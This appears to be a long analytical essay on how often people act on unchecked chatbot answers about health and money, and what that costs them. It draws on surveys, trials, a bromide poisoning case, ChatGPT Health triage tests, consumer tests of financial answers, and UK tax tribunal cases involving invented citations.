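Checking every answer is impractical. Someone who asks twenty questions a day and spends ten minutes checking each answer would spend more than three hours a day on checking. Answers are also improving, so a rule that was right for last year's chatbot may lead people to check this year's more than they need to. In the part of the broadcasters' study that repeated an earlier BBC test, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 to 37 per cent within months.

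People also make mistakes without chatbots, such as misreading web pages or taking bad advice from friends, so an unchecked AI answer needs to be compared with what the user would otherwise have relied on. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for the UK AI Security Institute in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*. They asked 1,147 people in the UK to research topics such as immigration and climate change, using either a chatbot or an ordinary internet search. Participants rated how much they agreed with true and false statements before and after doing the research.

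Both groups came to believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones, by about the same amount. The chatbot users took an average of 17.9 minutes, against 19.8 for the other group. In a further study of 1,711 people, participants learned just as well when the researchers had instructed the chatbot to be persuasive or to flatter their existing views. The models are now old, and current ones would probably do at least as well.

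This is good evidence against the idea that getting information from chatbots leaves people generally misinformed. But within the margin of error, the benefit from chatbots could be anywhere from about a third smaller than the benefit from searching to 50% larger. Participants also spent several minutes on each topic, which is different from reading one reply and acting on it. And an average over well-covered political issues can't show how often someone gets a wrong answer about their own medicine or booking, where a single error could have serious consequences.

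Accuracy has not improved steadily either. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the share of chatbot replies repeating false claims about the news rose from 18 to 35 per cent in a year. NewsGuard, which ran the tests, attributes the low earlier figure to chatbots often declining to answer. Users look elsewhere when a chatbot declines, but may stop looking once they get a confident wrong answer. Even when accuracy does improve, people may respond by asking about more important things, so total losses could still rise.

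The case for relying on unchecked answers is therefore strong for most everyday questions, and for general reading on subjects that many good sources cover. It is weakest when a wrong answer could do a lot of harm and a good check is easy, as when an answer about a medicine can be checked against its leaflet.

### False beliefs and bad decisions

In a hypothetical case, a chatbot is right 99.9 per cent of the time, and a man wrongly thinks that a human editor approves each of its answers. He asks it about his £2,000 holiday and doesn't phone the travel company to check the answer. The call would cost £10 and be worth £1.60 on average, so he is right not to make it, and his false belief does him no harm. If he learned the truth and began to phone about every such answer, he would lose an average of £8.40 per call.

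If the amount at risk rises to £100,000, a check that costs £10 is worth £80, and he should make it. But if he thinks only one answer in 10,000 is wrong because he trusts the editor, he will value the check at £8 and skip it. With the same chatbot, the same belief was harmless when he had £2,000 at stake, but it is now a costly mistake.

People can also decide badly when they know that nobody has checked the answer. Olivier Toubia, a business professor at Columbia University, told Ortiz that many people accept that AI Overviews are right only 90 per cent of the time, yet assume that every answer they get will be one of the correct ones. A woman who thinks this way about her holiday makes the same £70 mistake as one who thinks an editor has checked the answer. She would learn nothing new from a notice saying "Nobody has checked this answer", but she might learn something from one saying "One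 in twenty answers like this is wrong, and you could lose £2,000".

Someone else might believe the editor exists but think that editors are careless. He would put the chance of error at 5 per cent and make the call. A count of people who wrongly think that answers have been checked would therefore include some who lose nothing by it, and miss others who know the truth and still take bad risks. The belief is most dangerous in people who conclude from it that the answer can't be wrong, because if the chance of error is zero, no loss is large enough to make a check seem worthwhile.

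## Health: patients and clinicians acting on unchecked advice

A wrong answer about a medicine or a symptom injures someone only if nobody catches it in time. A doctor, nurse or pharmacist would normally catch it, so an error seems most likely to go unnoticed when people act on a chatbot's answer without seeing a professional.

### How many people ask, and what they do next

In a Pew survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, 34 per cent said they had used a chatbot for at least one of eight health reasons (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). A quarter of all adults had used one to find out what was causing their symptoms, and 15 per cent to help decide whether to go to a doctor. If a wrong answer persuades someone not to go, no doctor has a chance to notice the mistake.

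Of those who used chatbots for health, 95 per cent found the information at least somewhat helpful. This is weak evidence that the information was accurate, because people often feel helped by an answer without learning whether it was true.

KFF (2026) asked 1,343 American adults in February and March what they did after consulting AI:

| | Physical health | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI for advice in the past year | 29% | 16% |
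| Share of those users who did not follow up with a professional | 42% | 58% |
| Share of all adults who used AI and did not follow up | about 12% | about 9% |

Most of these people probably came to no harm. Many health questions don't need a doctor, and some people ask a chatbot to explain a diagnosis a doctor has already given them. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, describes a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults in late 2025. The most common subject among recent users was nutrition or exercise.

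Gallup also found that 14 per cent of people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days said its advice had led them to skip a visit to a professional. Gallup projects this to 14 million adults, which looks too high. Only a quarter of adults had used AI for health at all, and 14 per cent of that group is about nine million people. Some of the skipped visits would have been a waste of time and money, but nobody knows what share.

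The people who skipped visits mostly did not have great faith in the answers. Only 4 per cent of recent users strongly trusted the accuracy of AI health information. Even if every one of them had skipped a visit, they would account for less than a third of the people who did. People can evidently act on advice they only half believe, so mistaken beliefs about checking can't explain all of the risk. (Deloitte's finding that 38 per cent of UK users who had asked for health advice think AI is always accurate suggests that they may explain some of it.)

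People also turn to AI for health advice partly because of cost and convenience. In KFF's March poll, 19 per cent of people who used AI for health gave being unable to afford a professional as a major reason, and 18 per cent said they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. Among users under 30, the figures were 29 and 38 per cent. PBS describes Wilson, an assistant principal who sometimes works 70 hours a week and uses ChatGPT and Copilot to decide whether an ailment justifies taking time off for an appointment. Wilson could see a doctor but would lose working time. People who can't afford a doctor may have only a search engine as an alternative, so for them the chatbot doesn't replace a professional's check.

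Search engines also show AI answers to people who didn't ask for them. In April 2025, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 63 per cent of people who search for health information online considered AI-generated results at least somewhat reliable. Only 8 per cent said they rarely or never went beyond the AI answer, and 65 per cent said they always or often followed links to other pages. Browsing records show clicks on cited sources in only about 1 per cent of visits, so many respondents probably overstated how often they follow links, although people may well click more when they are worried about their health.

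Seeing a doctor does not guarantee that the doctor will correct the answer either. In the same survey, 46 per cent said they rarely or never talked to their doctor about health information they had seen online. For example, a patient might see a doctor about blood pressure and not mention a supplement that a chatbot recommended.

In a small survey from May 2024, Yun and Bickmore (2025, *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*) asked people directly about checking and acting on health information. Of the 63 who had used chatbots for health, 12 had cross-checked the information and 30 had followed the advice. Both rates were lower than for search engines, perhaps because people were treating chatbots as a source of ideas that they didn't intend to act on. With only 63 people, the rates are very uncertain.

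### Whether patients can tell a good answer from a bad one

Americans seem to be growing more confident that they can judge chatbots. In KFF's 2024 poll, most people doubted that they could tell true from false in a chatbot's responses. When KFF (2026) asked specifically about health information in May 2026, 56 per cent said they were confident, as did 69 per cent of those who used AI for health at least monthly. The questions differ, so the wording may explain part of the change.

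This confidence is probably misplaced. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had a language model answer 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a website where doctors reply. Four practising doctors judged the accuracy of each AI answer. Based on their ratings, the researchers classed 56 per cent of the answers as high accuracy and the rest as low accuracy.

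The researchers then ran three experiments with 100 members of the public in each. In the first, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They did about as well as chance, guessing correctly 50 per cent of the time for doctors' answers and low-accuracy AI answers, and 53 per cent of the time for high-accuracy AI answers. They were fairly sure of their guesses, whether right or wrong.

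People who did not know who had written the answers rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers. They also reported a strong tendency to follow the advice, even when it was potentially harmful or would send them to a doctor unnecessarily.

One example shows why patients find it so difficult to judge AI answers. A patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema (air trapped under the skin). The doctor on HealthTap said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. The AI said the surgery might help but that "this is not guaranteed". Someone who doesn't know what causes the condition could easily think the AI's answer was the more careful of the two.

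The experiment provides weaker evidence than the title suggests. An answer went into the low-accuracy group if most of the four doctors rated its accuracy "maybe" or worse, so some of these answers were doubtful rather than wrong. The doctors' answers were also a low standard to match, because they were hurried forum posts, some with spelling mistakes, and participants found them harder to understand than the AI's. None of the participants was ill, and they only said what they would do. But these details don't change the main finding that people without medical training could not pick out the answers that doctors doubted. There is little reason to think they would do better with today's more fluent chatbots.

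### What happened when the public used models that knew the answer

A more accurate model may not be enough to solve the problem. In the largest experiment on the subject, people who used the models did badly even though the models were already good at naming the illness. Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Each read one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as one about a 20-year-old student who develops a terrible headache at the cinema. They had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

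The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would at home, which for most meant a search engine or their own knowledge. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models:

| Stage | Named at least one relevant condition |
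|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 66 to 73%, depending on the model |
| Participant's final answer after using the model | fewer than 34.5% |

Some of the loss occurred because participants left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned further symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

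The rest of the loss occurred after the model had made a correct suggestion. The models typically offered about two possible conditions, a third of which were correct, and participants chose among them only slightly better than chance. Roughly half of the people whose chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition left it out of their final answer.

People who used their own methods had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with chatbot users. The groups did not detectably differ on the more important question of what to do. About 43 per cent of all participants chose correctly, and chatbot users and the others both tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

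This trial supports the argument about unchecked answers, though few of the participants' errors look like overreliance. Many people ignored a correct suggestion, which is closer to underreliance, and others received a poor answer because they had described the problem badly. A notice that nobody had checked the answer would not have helped either group, and might have led more people to dismiss correct suggestions. The trial also gives no reason to think that chatbots lead people to worse decisions about seeking care than search engines do. It shows that testing a model on its own is a poor way to predict what its users will decide.

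When patients describe their symptoms incompletely, doctors ask questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and the patient's history alone matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. Someone with a severe headache may not think to mention that it began suddenly, but a doctor will ask, because a sudden onset can indicate a bleed. A patient who consults only a chatbot has no doctor to judge its answer, and also misses this questioning unless the chatbot asks the same questions.

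### What newer models change

The models in the Oxford trial are now two years old, and newer ones have more medical knowledge. That should make only a limited difference, because the old models already named a relevant condition in 95 per cent of scenarios when given all the facts. They had much more room to improve at recommending what to do, which they got right only 56 per cent of the time without a user involved, and at asking about symptoms that users had left out. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether real users will benefit.

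Tests with simulated patients can't settle this, because simulated patients seem to be easier to help than real ones. When Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with a language model playing each participant, the simulated users named a relevant condition 61 per cent of the time, far more often than the real ones, and had difficulty with different scenarios. *MedPI* (2026), which also used simulated patients, found that GPT-5 scored comparatively well on core medical skills but still far below what safe use would require, and it may do worse with real patients.

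The most direct evidence on a newer consumer product comes from a test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* describes the test, in which Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 60 cases and presented each in 16 variations, giving 960 responses. Three doctors had independently decided how urgent each case was. ChatGPT Health did well on the moderately urgent cases, but it rated 65 per cent of the non-urgent cases as more urgent than the doctors had, and 52 per cent of the emergencies as less urgent.

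Someone who sees a doctor unnecessarily wastes an afternoon, but the doctor can correct the mistake, which doesn't happen when someone stays at home with an emergency. According to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*, the product directed patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, to an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours when they needed an emergency department. It handled textbook emergencies such as strokes well but did poorly when the danger was less obvious. Patients are also more likely to recognise a stroke than ketoacidosis, so the product was least reliable where they would find it hardest to notice an error.

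The test result is far below OpenAI's figure of more than 99 per cent for its latest GPT-5 models, but both could be accurate. OpenAI may have used more obvious emergencies, or the models may have improved since the researchers ran their test. Ramaswamy and colleagues also used case descriptions written by doctors, whereas real patients give messier accounts. The published evidence doesn't show whether the current product is closer to failing in half of emergencies or in one in a hundred, a difference that matters greatly to a patient deciding whether to go to hospital.

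### A confirmed injury, and errors with no known victim

The best-documented injury is a poisoning that Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk described in 2025 in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*. A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. Bromide was once a common sedative, and large amounts cause confusion, paranoia and hallucinations.

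His blood bromide was about 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He tried to leave the hospital, and doctors held him for psychiatric treatment. He recovered during a three-week stay.

The poisoning is certain, but ChatGPT's exact role is unclear because the doctors never saw the man's conversation with it. He may have asked a chemistry question to which bromide was a reasonable answer. When the doctors asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its reply included bromide. The reply noted that context mattered, but it contained no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know, which a doctor presumably would have asked. The man had studied nutrition at university, so he knew something about the subject.

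Nothing stopped him, because he did not ask a professional, the shop sold him the chemical, and he felt no immediate effect that would have warned him. The fourth premise requires only that some cases like this occur, but one case does not show how common they are.

In another case report, from 2024, Saenger and colleagues describe a man who had vision problems after a heart procedure. He relied on ChatGPT's mistaken assessment of his symptoms and delayed seeking care for a transient ischaemic attack, a brief blockage of blood flow to the brain that often precedes a stroke. The delay was dangerous, but harm from a delay is harder to prove than harm from a poisoning, because no one can be certain what earlier treatment would have achieved.

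Journalists have found many more errors in AI health advice than doctors have found injuries caused by it. In January 2026, the *Guardian* reported several wrong or misleading health answers in Google's AI Overviews. One advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. The charity Pancreatic Cancer UK said this was the opposite of what patients should do, because they may struggle to take in enough calories to withstand chemotherapy or surgery. Another gave normal ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for factors such as age and sex, so a seriously ill person might have concluded that their results were fine. A third wrongly listed a smear test as a test for vaginal cancer.

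Google replied that many of the examples came from incomplete screenshots, and that the summaries linked to reputable sources and recommended expert advice. It later stopped showing AI Overviews for some searches about liver tests. Google also said that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many instances the information was not inaccurate. That may be true of the liver ranges, which can be correct for a typical adult and still mislead a particular patient, but it is a poor defence of the advice on pancreatic cancer.

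The *Guardian* did not identify anyone injured by these summaries, but injuries could have gone unnoticed. A patient with pancreatic cancer who ate too little would look much like others with the disease, who often lose weight anyway.

### Clinicians who rely on AI

A doctor who uses AI can recognise many errors that a patient would miss. But the patient has good reason to think that whatever the doctor writes or says has been checked, so an error the doctor misses is less likely to be questioned afterwards.

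Many doctors now use software that transcribes a consultation and drafts the notes. Koenecke and colleagues (2024) tested Whisper, an OpenAI transcription model, and found that about 1 per cent of its transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. Nearly two-fifths of these made-up passages were potentially harmful, for example because they referred to violence. The recordings were not of medical consultations, and many of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that produces long pauses, so the rate in a clinic could be quite different. Whisper has improved since then.

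The Associated Press reported in 2024 that more than 30,000 clinicians were using Nabla's note-taking tool, which was built on Whisper. Nabla deleted the original audio for what it called data safety reasons, so a doctor could check the draft note only against memory, perhaps after seeing a dozen other patients. If the draft omits an allergy and the doctor doesn't notice, the next doctor will see an official record that a colleague appears to have approved.

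Decision support, meaning software that suggests a diagnosis or treatment, poses a different problem, because the doctor may give up a correct opinion of their own. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. They then compared how often radiologists chose the correct category:

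| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

More experienced people made fewer mistakes after a wrong suggestion, but even the most experienced group, which had only five people, was wrong more often than right. This is automation bias in people whose job is to look at the evidence. The images with wrong suggestions may have been somewhat harder to read, which would exaggerate the effect, but probably not by enough to explain so large a drop.

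Training in AI does not remove the problem. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, along with ChatGPT's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Those shown only sound recommendations scored 85 per cent on average, while those shown deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73 per cent. The doctors caught some of the errors, since accepting all of them would presumably have lowered their scores further.

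Doctors also reject good advice. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and did worse than the AI alone. In another study they cite, doctors who used a language model diagnosed cases only slightly better than doctors without one, and the model alone again did better. If a hospital relies on doctors to catch an AI's mistakes, they will therefore catch some, but they will also overrule the AI in some cases where it is right. As models improve, overruling correct answers could come to do more harm than missing wrong ones.

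### The benefits, and the injuries nobody counts

Chatbots have almost certainly helped some patients. In the Gallup survey, 22 per cent of people who had used AI for health said it had helped them identify a problem earlier, and 19 per cent said it had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures. A smaller share, 11 per cent of recent users, said it had given them advice they believed was unsafe. But all three figures are users' own judgements, and users are more likely to notice a problem found early, which they usually learn of from a doctor, than bad advice, which they may never find out was bad.

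AI suggestions have sometimes helped patients. In 2023, an American mother whose son had seen 17 doctors about chronic pain entered details from his scan notes into ChatGPT, which suggested tethered cord syndrome, a disorder of the spinal cord. She took the suggestion to a neurosurgeon, who confirmed it. The suggestion was valuable because the neurosurgeon checked it before anyone acted on it. If it had been wrong, the family would have wasted an appointment.

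The strongest evidence of benefit comes from using AI to check clinicians. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, reported on a tool that reviewed clinicians' decisions during visits and alerted them to possible mistakes. Across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, clinicians who had the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it, according to doctors who reviewed a sample of the records. Patients in the two groups did not clearly differ in whether they said they felt better. OpenAI has an interest in the result, but a trial on this scale in working clinics is much more informative than a test with written cases. The trial does not show that a patient alone with a chatbot would benefit similarly.

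For people who can't reach a doctor, an imperfect chatbot may well be better than nothing. In the Oxford trial, people using chatbots made about as good decisions about seeking care as people using search engines or their own knowledge. Chatbots could do better for people who struggle to search, and for people with an unusual illness, since the trial used common conditions.

To weigh these benefits against the harm, researchers would need to know how many people are injured by chatbot advice. When a medicine causes an unexpected reaction, doctors can report it to a national regulator, and enough reports can reveal a danger that no single doctor would notice. No comparable system routinely collects reports of injuries that follow chatbot advice. Doctors have no standard reason to ask whether a patient consulted a chatbot, and hospital records typically list the illness but not where the patient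 got the idea to delay care.

The injuries that get noticed are therefore likely to be the unusual ones. Doctors wrote about the man with bromide poisoning because the condition is now rare and he could tell them how it began. If a woman with ketoacidosis waits two days because a chatbot suggested a routine appointment, she looks to doctors like any other patient who waited too long. Delays caused by chatbot advice could be common without anyone noticing, whereas doctors would probably have noticed by now if unusual poisonings were common.

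Without such records, nobody can say how often health chatbots lead to injury, whether they do so more often than search engines, or whether newer models have lowered the rate. It doesn't follow from the small number of published cases that chatbots are safe, or from the large number of wrong answers in tests that they are injuring many people. Emergency departments could begin to fill the gap by asking patients what they consulted before coming in and how long they waited as a result, though this would miss people who took a chatbot's advice and never came.

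## Finance: tax, investment and debt answers taken on trust

A UK firm needs authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority, the financial regulator, to advise people on investments. Its adviser must ask about the customer's finances, aims and willingness to risk a loss, and may recommend only what suits that customer. Someone who loses money through bad advice can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the firm to pay. If the firm has gone bust, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme may pay instead.

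The FCA doesn't read each recommendation, but the adviser first assesses whether it suits the customer. That check can fail badly. *FCA*, a March 2026 legal update from CMS, describes a firm that the FCA fined £897,840 for poorly advising people to give up defined-benefit pensions, which guarantee an income for life. An adviser and a director agreed to pay £160,000 between them towards customers' compensation.

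A general chatbot's answer comes with none of these protections. The FCA does not regulate such chatbots, though it thinks a tool built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within its remit. Fatchett disputes this in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, because the FCA itself acknowledges that people use general chatbots to make investment decisions.

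Lewis Silkin's *FCA Perimeter Report 2026* (2026) describes a new middle tier, "targeted support", which lets authorised firms offer guidance designed for a group of customers instead of one person. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report for the FCA, points out that a chatbot's answer may draw on much more detail about the individual. Someone who types in their salary, debts and pension can therefore get a more personal recommendation from a chatbot than from targeted support, but no firm is responsible for whether it suits them.

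However, only 9 per cent of UK consumers use a traditional adviser. For most people, the alternative to a chatbot is a search engine, a friend or doing nothing.

### Who asks about money, and what protection they expect

In January 2025, DRCF found that 12 per cent of people who used generative AI in their personal lives had sought help with financial decisions, rising to 23 per cent among daily users. It asked part of its sample how confident they were that an AI tool trained on public tax rules could correctly calculate the tax on a lump sum from a pension. Overall, 32 per cent were confident and 34 per cent were not. Among daily users, 63 per cent were confident, compared with 16 per cent of non-users. For investment recommendations, 33 per cent were confident and 33 per cent were not.

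People said they were warier of AI on money than on most other subjects. Only 19 per cent would consider using an AI search summary for financial information, compared with 53 per cent for recipes. But people who face a difficult financial decision often do turn to AI. Mills reports an April 2026 survey of 5,026 UK adults with bank accounts, which asked who had looked for various financial products in the past year and whether they had used AI to help:

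| Product | Share of adults who looked for or used it | Share of those who used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Debt advice | 2% | 45% |
| Shares and funds | 10% | 34% |
| Pensions | 5% | 29% |
| Current accounts | 19% | 21% |
| Savings accounts | 32% | 15% |
| Home insurance | 31% | 8% |

The debt figure is uncertain because it comes from only about 100 people. But people appear to use AI most for decisions they would traditionally have taken to an expert. They mostly use it to explain and compare options, and make the final choice themselves.

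Many people don't expect compensation if an AI answer costs them money. When DRCF described someone who lost money by following AI investment advice, 53 per cent said the person could not seek compensation. For a tax penalty caused by an AI miscalculation, 41 per cent said the same, while 27 per cent thought the tax authority, HMRC, would waive the penalty because AI had made the mistake. In the 2026 survey, only 40 per cent correctly said there is no formal route to redress after following a general chatbot's financial advice. The rest didn't know or thought some protection existed.

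Younger investors seem particularly confused about their protections. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports a July 2026 survey of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. It found that 44 per cent wrongly believed AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32 per cent expected the Ombudsman or the compensation scheme to cover them if it went wrong.

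Anyone who believes that the rules on advice apply comes close to believing that answers are checked beforehand, because the rules would require somebody to make sure that a recommendation suited the customer. But some of the 44 per cent may have been thinking of AI tools run by banks, which the FCA does oversee.

Wrongly expecting compensation can be costly even for someone who knows how often chatbots are wrong. Suppose an investor with £5,000 at stake thinks that one answer in ten is wrong. That gives her good reason to check, but if she also thinks the compensation scheme would repay her, checking seems to protect almost none of her money. She might change her mind if she learned that she would bear the loss herself.

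In the same survey, 86 per cent understood the need to check the sources an AI cites, and 38 per cent thought it fine to base an investment decision solely on AI output, so at least 24 per cent must have said both. Perhaps they see checking as good practice in general but don't expect to need it for their own decisions.

### Tests of chatbots on money questions

In 2025, researchers at the UK consumer organisation Which? asked chatbots, "how should I invest my £25k annual Isa allowance?" The question contained a deliberate mistake, as people can pay at most £20,000 a year into ISAs, which are tax-free savings or investment accounts. Which?'s *Can you trust AI?* reports that ChatGPT and Copilot both missed the mistake, and that ChatGPT gave advice that could have led a saver to break HMRC's rules. In an accompanying survey of 4,189 adults, 17 per cent said they relied on AI for financial advice.

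A Which? journalist later asked ChatGPT what to do with a £25,000 lump sum, without mentioning an allowance, and it suggested putting £20,000 in a cash ISA and the rest elsewhere. Which?'s *Can AI really find you the best savings deal?* reports that ChatGPT did worse on current rates, quoting a higher rate for a Marcus account than the account then paid. ChatGPT may have answered better on ISAs this time because the model was newer or because the question didn't contain a false figure.

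In a larger test in 2026, Which? put 15 common money questions to free versions of five AI tools and had its experts grade the answers. Gemini scored highest for accuracy, at 67 per cent, followed by Copilot at 66, Google's AI Overviews at 61, and ChatGPT and Perplexity, both at 58. These are average marks, and an answer could lose marks for leaving something out, so the scores don't mean that a third or more of the answers were wrong.

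The tools did well on questions with stable, widely published answers, such as how equity release works. Many of the errors involved facts that change over time or differ between countries. Copilot and AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024, and ChatGPT referred people with lost pensions to a service that no longer exists. When a question about travel insurance didn't mention the UK, three of the tools gave American information. ChatGPT also invented a savings product.

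Google objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample, and OpenAI said it got different results in its own tests with search switched on. Google is right that the test is too small to rank the tools reliably or estimate how often they are wrong, but any of these errors could affect someone's decision.

### What a wrong allowance costs

The ISA error would probably cost a saver very little. A saver who accepts the £25,000 figure might, in April 2026, pay £15,000 into one cash ISA and £10,000 into another. A single provider would normally refuse to take more than £20,000, but neither provider can see the other account. If the extra £5,000 earns 4 per cent, the saver gets £200 of taxable interest. The tax would be £80 for someone who pays at 40 per cent and has used up their separate allowance for savings interest, but a basic-rate taxpayer with few other savings would owe nothing.

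She would have owed the same £80 if she had put the £5,000 in an ordinary account, so the main harm from the mistake is lost time and worry. But she won't find out about it quickly, because HMRC can't add up her payments until ISA providers report them after the tax year ends, about a year after she asked the question.

Relying on an outdated capital gains allowance could cost much more. People can now make £3,000 of gains a year before paying tax, but until April 2023 the figure was £12,300. A higher-rate taxpayer who read the old figure, sold shares at a gain of £12,000 and reported nothing would owe 24 per cent of £9,000, or £2,160.

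He would have owed most of that tax even if the chatbot had been right. But if he had spent a minute looking up the allowance on the government's website, he could have sold half the shares before the tax year ended and half after, used two years' allowances and saved £720. If HMRC also charges a penalty of 20 per cent of the unpaid tax, he pays another £432. The wrong figure has then cost him £1,152 plus interest, which may build up for years before HMRC notices.

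### Invented cases at the tax tribunal

The 20 per cent rate comes from a real dispute. Felicity Harber appealed against a £3,265 penalty for failing to tell HMRC that she owed £16,326 in capital gains tax. The Law Gazette reports that she cited nine fabricated decisions in which taxpayers with similar excuses had won. Kingsley Napley (2024) notes that she had not taken professional advice on the tax because it would have been "expensive".

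According to *AI at the tax tribunal* (Cattell, 2026), Harber said a friend in a solicitor's office had given her the cases. The friend's workplace may have given her some reason to think someone competent had checked them. The tribunal accepted that she didn't know the cases were false or how to find out.

Marc Gunnarsson won his first case, over £12,918 in pandemic support payments, but HMRC appealed. He represented himself, and Scottish Financial News' *Judge scolds taxpayer who used AI to fight HMRC* reports that HMRC officials noticed three fictitious decisions in his written argument. ICAS's *Guidance from the Upper Tribunal on using AI* describes one in which a tribunal had supposedly found HMRC's guidance on the payments unclear, which would have supported his case. ICAEW's *Use of AI criticised in tax case* reports that the judges did not consider him "highly culpable", because he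 may not have understood that the material was fictitious.

A warning about particular citations may not be enough to make someone check later ones. In the First-tier Tribunal case *Omar Rafique v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2026), HMRC was pursuing a man for £51,203. In May 2025, a judge told him that the references for the cases he had cited were incorrect and led to irrelevant cases. Two months later, he sent two more emails citing wrong or irrelevant cases, and one email still contained the instruction "insert date if known". The tribunal found that AI had written the emails and that he had not reviewed them.

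Even then, the tribunal found no evidence that Rafique had known that AI can invent cases or that he should check them. This is better evidence that he had never considered whether anyone had checked the answers than that he thought someone had. The tribunal refused to revive his appeal because he had repeatedly failed to supply the decisions he wanted to challenge, not because of the invented cases.

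*Tribunal slams self-represented taxpayer over non-existent cases and misused legal authorities* (Robbie, 2026) describes a similar dispute in Australia. There is little sign that the false citations themselves cost these taxpayers money. HMRC and the judges looked up the cases before relying on them, so the citations mostly wasted public time. A taxpayer who copies a wrong allowance into a return has no opponent looking for the mistake, so the tribunal cases are weak evidence of how often AI causes errors in people's tax.

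### Accountants, banks and their supervisors

People who pay a professional have much better reason to think that someone has checked the work, but they can still be wrong. Gary Elden represented himself at a hearing, but a firm of chartered accountants had prepared his written argument, which summarised five earlier cases. Cattell reports that the tribunal concluded AI had produced the summaries and that nobody had checked them carefully enough. It called this "professional incompetence" by any regulated person or firm involved. In *Gary Elden v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2026), the First-tier Tribunal nevertheless let his appeal continue. For the next hearing, it required a signed statement of who had checked what. Professional bodies issued guidance on using AI in tax work the same month.

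Banks and other retail financial firms mostly keep a person involved when they use AI, according to the Mills Review. Existing rules hold named senior managers accountable for what their firms do, so a bank can't blame its software for bad advice. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, those rules are expected to stay the same, with clarification of how they apply to more autonomous AI. The same principle should apply if an analyst copies a wrong profit figure from a chatbot into a research note, since the firm that publishes the note is responsible for it.

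Human review can mean different things, though. Mills distinguishes an "approver", who authorises each action an AI prepares, from an "observer", who watches the results while the AI acts within set limits. An approver checks each action beforehand, at least if they read what they approve. An observer may notice a pattern of bad recommendations, but only after some customers have received them. Mills expects many firms to move towards the observer's role by 2030, and calls for a clearer account of what human oversight involves.

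Supervisors have done less about chatbots outside the regulated firms. Parliament's Treasury Committee warned in January that unregulated financial advice from AI search engines could mislead customers (Freshfields, 2026). In July, Mills recommended that within three to six months the FCA review how people use general chatbots to manage their money and what harm results.

### Why so few losses are on record

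There are few confirmed cases of people losing money because they followed a chatbot's wrong answer. Debt advisers told the Mills review team about clients who had first asked a general AI service and got wrong information, and whom they had to steer back to a safer course. The review gives no numbers, and in these cases the advisers caught the error. In the DRCF survey, about one in ten users who had noticed problems with AI output said it had caused harm, but the harms included scams, mistakes at work and students caught using AI.

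Caution probably explains part of the shortage. Most people still manage their money without AI, and most of those who use it want an explanation rather than a decision. This is less reassuring for debt and investments, where use is much higher and mistakes can be expensive.

Losses could also be common without anyone recording them. Customers of a regulated adviser have good reason to complain because they may get their money back, and their complaints can reveal a pattern. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice has no equivalent way to get money back, and only 6 per cent of DRCF's respondents had ever sought redress over a problem with generative AI. If HMRC penalises a taxpayer for using an old allowance, it may well record the error but not where the figure came from.

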